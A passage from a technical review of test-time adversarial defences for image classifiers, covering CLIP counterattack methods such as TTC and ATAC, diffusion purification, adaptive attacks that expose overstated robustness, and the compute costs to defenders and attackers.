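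These defences add a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues found that one dent step multiplied the computation for a prediction by 3.6 and ten steps multiplied it by 25.9, so each further step took about as much computation as 2.5 ordinary predictions. At that rate, the 20 steps of Hedge Defense would multiply it by roughly 50. The contrastive defence takes 40 steps, each on several altered versions of the picture.

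### Counterattacks for CLIP

Work on recovery continued after the negative results of 2022, but much of it moved to CLIP, which assigns an image the label whose text description has the embedding most similar to the image's. Adversarial training of such a large model takes a lot of computation and can make it worse at handling new kinds of images, so a defence that leaves the model unchanged is attractive.

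Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that PGD attacks leave images unusually stable. A little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. (Wu and colleagues had found attacked images more sensitive to small noise than clean ones.) Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), first adds uniform noise of up to 4/255 and measures the relative shift

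‖h(x' + n) − h(x')‖ / ‖h(x')‖

where h is CLIP's image encoder and n is the noise. If the shift is at least 0.2, the image passes as normal and keeps only the noise. Otherwise TTC takes a few gradient steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, within 4/255 of x', and combines the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight.

Xing and colleagues tested TTC and several older methods on 16 datasets. The table gives average accuracies. Transformation ensembling combines predictions on flipped and cropped copies of the image.

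| Defence | Clean images | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| Transformation ensembling | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% | 20.63% |

TTC used two steps against the weaker attack and five against the stronger one, which lowered clean accuracy to 55.99%. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when the defender doesn't know the attack radius and so can't choose between these settings. The drop in clean accuracy also varied, and on ImageNet it was 10.3 points even with two steps.

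In these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but didn't know that the defender would use TTC. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack could circumvent it. An attacker might do this by exploiting the noise check. If the attack makes the embedding sensitive enough to noise, TTC never starts its counterattack and adds only random noise to the image, and random noise alone gave almost no protection in the table.

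Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, object that moving away from the attacked embedding need not mean moving towards the right one. Their method creates five altered versions of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and compares each embedding with the original's. If the five differences point in nearly the same direction, ATAC takes this as a sign of an attack and moves the embedding a long way along their average. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign from the explanation, and would push the embedding away from those of the altered versions.)

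Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 19.74% for TTC. Its accuracy on clean images was only 60.20%. The 80.94% can't be its true robust accuracy, because an attacker can always choose δ = 0 and submit the clean image. PGD was helping the defence by raising its accuracy above the clean level.

Su and Balogh recognise the problem and suggest that an attack that increases the true-label loss reveals the true label, because it pushes the embedding directly away from that label. They tested this on six datasets. ATAC's average fell from 81.36% to 54.13% when each attack stopped at the first wrong label, and to 35.44% when the attack aimed for a chosen wrong label.

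They also raised the attack radius to 127.5/255, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 98.25%. At that radius an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which would leave any classifier right about 10% of the time. This is a clear case of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

Su and Balogh then designed two attacks on ATAC's whole pipeline. The "avoid" attack tries to fool CLIP without triggering the correction. The "lure" attack triggers the correction on purpose and makes it lead to a wrong label. They also ran two adaptive attacks on TTC under the same names. For TTC, "lure" keeps the embedding close to where it was before the counterattack, while "avoid" raises the classification loss and the distance between the two embeddings together. The average accuracies on six datasets at 4/255 were:

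| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 16.46% | 76.67% |
| Avoid | 2.78% | 24.25% |
| Lure | 1.28% | 7.21% |

ATAC therefore loses more than 90% of its apparent robustness. Su and Balogh call the remaining robustness nontrivial, and it is higher than TTC's. But these are the first attacks on ATAC and they come from its own developers, and a better attack could lower the figure further.

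Other recent work on CLIP also assumes that attackers don't know about the defence. Under this assumption, *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports an average gain of 52.41% in robust accuracy at 1/255. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) extends TTC but acknowledges that test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed against them. Even without such attacks, a fixed defence can fail as the attack radius grows. Malik and colleagues found that transformation ensembling had single-digit accuracy by 4/255 and almost none at 16/255.

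### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds Gaussian noise to x', removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation, so the defender doesn't need to compute the gradient of any label's loss or choose a direction in which to move x'.

Purification, unlike the other recovery methods, has a simple guarantee against informed attackers. Suppose the pipeline labels the clean picture correctly with probability p, and uses x' only through its noisy version. By the smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues, it then labels x' correctly with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, an attacker limited to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can't lower the probability below about 61%. But if the attacker shifts every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the bound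 is only about 1.4%, so the evidence for purification at the usual ℓ∞ radius has to come from experiments.

Those experiments have been hard to do well because denoising takes many steps, and storing them all to compute an exact gradient takes a lot of memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that earlier studies often approximated the gradient or bypassed the diffusion model. DiffPure and GDMP, two well-known methods, did worse than originally claimed against attacks that used exact gradients averaged over the random noise. *ADBM* (2024) also argues that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure were insufficient, and it introduces a stronger attack. It finds that adding more noise raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy, which agrees with the role of σ in the bound.

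AutoAttack is an unreliable test here. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purification does better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. The paper still reports better worst-case results for its own method. It also describes an earlier guided-denoising method whose evaluation ignored the attack's effect on the guidance. An attack using the full gradient lowered that method's robust accuracy by 22.78%. If the guidance uses x' itself, the smoothing bound no longer applies, because the attacker's change can affect the result without passing through the noise.

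BPDA fails on these defences because it approximates their gradients poorly, not because they are robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean picture nearly unchanged, so treating them as the identity approximates their gradients well. Diffusion models change even clean pictures considerably, so the same approximation is inaccurate. The paper also finds that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths many different perturbations into a consistent change.

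Much of the protection depends on keeping the random noise secret. An attacker who knows the noise in advance knows the exact noisy picture and can shift it by any permitted δ. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the noise. This shows that denoising alone removes few of the errors. The figure does not measure robustness against an attacker who knows only the method, because the usual rules do not let the attacker know the noise.

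### What secrecy and computation buy

Defenders can reply that few real attackers know so much. Alfarra and colleagues argue that commercial services hide how their models work, but this argument is stronger for private models than for CLIP, whose weights anyone can download. With CLIP, the defender has to rely on attackers not knowing about the recovery step, and the code for TTC is public too. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies purification by image compression, repeats the older lesson that defences often seem more robust than they are without strong, tailored tests.

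A second reply concerns computation. Wang and colleagues argue that the computation a dynamic defence needs grows with the computation used by the attack, and that some users may accept slower answers if they are more reliable. Su and Balogh similarly count it in ATAC's favour that their adaptive attacks on it took about 0.65 seconds per picture, compared with less than 0.15 for TTC. Both times are too short to deter an attacker targeting a particular picture.

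The defender also has to run recovery on every input, while the attacker runs it only on the pictures under attack. Suppose recovery multiplies the compute for each prediction by 26, about the figure for ten steps of dent, and one picture in a thousand comes from an attacker who needs 100 predictions to perturb it. For every thousand pictures, the defence adds compute equal to 25,000 undefended predictions for the defender and 2,500 for the attacker. If the defence is random and the attacker has to average over 20 draws at each step of the attack, the attacker's extra compute rises to about 52,000 predictions. Private randomness can therefore make the defence add more compute for the attacker than for the defender, unless perturbations computed on the undefended network already work.
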